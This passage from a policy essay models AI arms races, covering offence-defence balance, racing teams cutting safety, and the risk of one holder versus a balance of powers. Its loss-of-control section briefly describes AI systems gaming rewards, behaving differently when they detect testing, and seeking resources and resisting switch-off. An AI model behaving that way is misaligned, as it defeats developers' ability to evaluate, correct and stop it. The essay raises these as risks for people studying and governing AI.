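Another of Waltz's arguments applies poorly to AI. When Britain launched the battleship Dreadnought in 1906, its range and firepower made older battleships obsolete. Nuclear missiles don't have to fight other missiles, so an old one that survives an attack can still destroy a city. But AI systems that attack and defend computer networks do fight each other, so a slightly better one might make its rivals nearly useless. A balance between them could be harder to maintain than a nuclear balance.

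### When criminals can hold the capability too

Deterrence works on a holder that has something to lose and that others can find. Unlike a state, a criminal gang may have no cities to lose, and its victims may never learn who attacked them.

Criminals have not built nuclear weapons, largely because the material is hard to make. But anyone can copy an open-weight model. Even if no company published its weights, better training methods would keep lowering the cost of building a model of a given ability, so more groups could afford one each year.

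Small individual risks add up when there are many holders. Suppose each holder has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of attempting something catastrophic. The chance that at least one tries in a given year is about 0.01 per cent with nine holders and 63 per cent with 100,000. Most attempts would presumably fail, but how many depends on the defences.

### Why attackers may gain first and defenders later

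Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens to the offence–defence balance when both sides invest more. Suppose a country can afford to wall off only half its border. An invader can go around the wall, so the money is mostly wasted. If the country doubles its spending and closes the gap, the whole wall becomes useful.

They found the same pattern in software. Suppose a system has *N* flaws. An attacker finds *A* of them, and the defender independently finds and repairs *D*. The attacker can expect to have *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N* flaws it can still use. If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker can expect to have 9 usable ones. If each finds 50, that number rises to 25, but if each finds 90, it falls back to 9.

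This formula covers a single attacker, but it is simple to extend to more holders. If ten attackers search independently, a flaw the defender missed is dangerous when any of them finds it.

| Flaws each party finds, out of 100 | Usable by a single attacker | Usable by at least one of ten attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 59 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

Extra attackers greatly increase the risk while defenders are weak, but they add little once defenders find nearly every vulnerability. The spread of a hacking model is therefore much less dangerous after defenders have had time to use it.

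Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce this pattern:

- A full defence at any one point stops the attack there.
- With enough investment, the defender can cover every point.
- Before that, the attacker can find gaps.
- The attack as a whole succeeds only if it succeeds at some point.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition, because interceptors sometimes miss and can get in each other's way. If each interceptor has a 90 per cent chance of hitting its target, 10 interceptors fired at 10 missiles let one through on average, and 1,000 fired at 1,000 let 100 through. Garfinkel and Dafoe were writing about a warship, but a country that wants to keep its second-strike capability benefits from the same arithmetic.

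The software result is less reassuring because it assumes that no new flaws appear and that defenders repair whatever they find. Companies write new software all the time, and hospitals may take months to install a repair. But if both sides use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender.

Garfinkel and Dafoe avoid predicting whether the result will bring peace, since scholars disagree about whether easy attack causes war. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* argues that states are worst off when attackers have a moderate advantage, because states then need large forces to deter attack and the wars that still happen are big. If that is right, a shift from easy attack to easy defence could leave states worse off before it leaves them better off.

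### Why racing teams cut safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The model works as follows:

1. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*. It chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
2. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score finishes first.
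3. The winner's AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.
4. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A high *μ* means that skill matters more than cutting corners.

If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, one of *n* teams that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. But it also adds a risk of *ε* in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that number is above 1, the team chooses complete safety.

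With *μ* at 2 and *e* at 1, teams in a two-team race take every precaution, while teams in a five-team race choose a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60 per cent chance of disaster. A team with more rivals is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own AI dangerous.

In this model, more knowledge makes catastrophe more likely. If every team knows how capable the others are, the strongest team wins, but its safety depends on its lead. The second team could overtake it only by giving up more safety than that lead. The leader can therefore set its safety level at its lead divided by the level of enmity between teams, *e*, because at that point overtaking is no longer worthwhile. At full enmity (*e* = 1), the leader's safety level equals its lead, so it would be 0.8 with a lead of 0.8 but only 0.1 with a lead of 0.1.

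| Chance of disaster when *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1 | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Each team knows only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Every team knows everyone's | 42% | 67% |

This is good theoretical support for the claim that a long lead improves safety. But in the model, better relations between rivals also reduce the risk. Halving the enmity cuts the risk for five teams in the top row from 60 to 20 per cent.

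Adding teams usually raises the risk of catastrophe, but it can lower it when teams know only their own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With *μ* at 5 and *e* at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk of catastrophe from 3 to 1.3 per cent.

### Does it help to know what rivals are doing?

The teams in that model choose their safety level once and can't react to each other, whereas real companies can slow down, watch their rivals and speed up again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can do this while safety research advances at a steady pace. If the more advanced firm gets too far ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

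The firms race when this risk is low. When it is high, the leader pauses out of self-interest until safety research or its rival catches up. At levels in between, the firms may race or hold back. Restraint is harder if they can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that stops holding back can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

Knowledge is therefore dangerous when a team can only use it to work out how little safety it can get away with, but useful when rivals can use it to check that the others are holding back. AI development today seems closer to the second case, which favours openness. But Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms agree on how dangerous the technology is, and a firm that thinks the danger is small may race anyway.

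Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how the number of competing companies affects the chance of catastrophe. A company that speeds up improves its own chance of winning the market, while its rivals share the danger it adds. In Gan's main example, the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two companies, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four or five. It would be 6 per cent if one rule set the pace for all of them.

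The 75 per cent comes from a scenario by another group, the AI Futures Project, so these numbers illustrate how competition could change the danger but don't measure how dangerous AI is. In the model, one company's restraint also achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly. In September 2026 six leading AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits, but it sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects it not to slow the race.

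In Gan's model, the race would end if every company published its findings immediately, because nobody could get ahead and all of them would slow to the pace set by the common rule. The model leaves out foreign rivals, and the only catastrophe it considers is people losing control of AI. Publishing everything might reduce that danger while giving criminals better tools. Late or partial sharing would also leave companies something to race for.

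### The risk that nobody wins

In earlier arms races, a country could lose the race or provoke a war. Rendall and colleagues argue that in an AI race, people could also lose control of the AI itself.

Developers train AI partly by rewarding the behaviour they want. A system may find an unintended way to earn the reward, or it may behave well in training for reasons nobody understands and then behave differently elsewhere. The most advanced systems can often tell when they are being tested, so good test results are weaker evidence than they seem. An AI can be dangerous without hating people, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and if nobody can switch the system off.

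People still disagree about how likely this is. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Fearon has asked how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that we can't yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that viruses were once hard to conceive of too. That is a fair answer to anyone who dismisses the risk, but it doesn't help us estimate how large the risk is.

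A race makes loss of control more likely. It leaves less time for safety research and draws people and money away from it. It also encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to work together on safety. Officials who think losing the race would be intolerable may accept a large risk of losing control.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add in *Against racing to AGI* that racing can make safety research less useful. Much of this research measures what AI can do and how much danger it poses, and some safety methods work only while AI stays below a certain level of ability. A country that races to build a lead, planning to use it for safety work later, may find that its methods no longer work.

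More developers also mean more chances for one of them to misjudge the danger. Suppose a new system is dangerous, and each developer able to build it has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it safe. The chance that somebody releases it is then 5 per cent with one developer, about 10 per cent with two, and about 40 per cent with ten. Rendall and colleagues call this problem the "unilateralist's curse", because the least cautious developer decides for everyone.

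They don't think an American lead would solve the problem, partly because the United States might not use it to work on safety. In their view, the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would have the right goals, although the White House accord is at least a small sign of it.

### Comparing the yearly risks

A rough calculation can compare relying on one holder with a balance. Let *h* be the yearly chance that a holder becomes untrustworthy, which the record of democracies and political promises suggests might be around 3 per cent. Let *w* be the yearly chance of war between the holders, and *k* the chance that the other holders deter one that has turned bad. The yearly risks of failure are then:

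- one holder: *h*
- a balance among *n* holders: *w* + *n* × *h* × (1 − *k*)

If *k* is 0.8, a balance between two holders fails at a yearly rate of *w* + 2 × 3% × 0.2, or *w* + 1.2 per cent. This balance is safer than one holder if *w* is below 1.8 per cent. With ten holders, bad holders alone add 6 per cent a year, so the balance is less safe than one holder even if war is impossible.

At this level of deterrence, a balance can be safer than a single holder only if it has fewer than five holders. Better deterrence would allow more holders. If *k* were 0.95, ten holders would be safer than one as long as *w* was below 1.5 per cent. For criminals whom nobody can deter, *k* is close to zero, so each extra criminal adds their full risk.

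We can't tell from the nuclear record whether *w* is below 1.8 per cent, because even at a yearly risk of 1.8 per cent, there would have been a 25 per cent chance of no nuclear war since 1949.

The calculation assumes that holders fail independently. If several governments turned authoritarian together, or several countries used copies of the same flawed model, fewer trustworthy holders would be left to deter the others. The calculation also uses the same *w* for any number of holders, although ten holders form 45 pairs that might fight and two form only one. Both simplifications make a balance among many holders look safer than it is. The calculation also makes a single holder look safer than it is, because it ignores the chance that a rival attacks to stop that holder from gaining its lead.

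The formulas also treat all failures as equally harmful. But a bad single holder might dominate everyone permanently, whereas if the balance failed, the result might be a war or an attack that survivors could recover from.

| Harm of permanent domination compared with war | Two holders are safer than one if *w* is below | Ten holders are safer than one if *w* is below |
|---|---|---|
| Half as bad | 0.3% | Never |
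| Equally bad | 1.8% | Never |
| Five times as bad | 13.8% | 9% |

People who fear permanent tyranny more than war should therefore accept a much riskier balance, even one with many holders, while those who think a nuclear war would be worse should be much more willing to rely on one holder. Domination is likely to be permanent only if the holder has a decisive advantage, and no AI developer appears to have one at the end of 2026. A bad holder with a lead of a few months would do less lasting damage.

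### Loss of control counts against both responses

Even a trustworthy holder with good intentions can lose control of its AI. A balance of power offers little protection against this, because it deters by threatening targets such as cities, and an escaped AI has none. Any assessment of either response therefore needs to include this risk, which depends on how much developers are rushing.

Suppose a developer has a 0.5 per cent chance of losing control each year if it takes its time and a 1 per cent chance if it races. The other numbers are the same as before, and all failures are equally harmful.

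| Situation | Added risk with one holder | Added risk with two holders | Two holders are safer if *w* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| The single holder has no close rival, while two holders would race | 0.5% | 2% | 0.3% |
| The single holder has no close rival, while two holders would agree to slow down | 0.5% | 1% | 1.3% |
| The single holder is racing one close follower, and two holders would also race | 2% | 2% | 1.8% |

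The top row is a serious argument for relying on one holder, but it applies only if no rival is close behind. The bottom row is closer to the present, when the leader's rivals are only months behind. The leader then has to hurry, and its follower might also lose control of its own AI. Relying on the leader doesn't reduce this danger unless its lead grows or everyone slows down.

Sharing safety research would help in all three situations. Rendall and colleagues point out that no government benefits when a rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Governments could share methods for controlling AI in the same way, although some of those methods also make AI more useful and could help a rival catch up.
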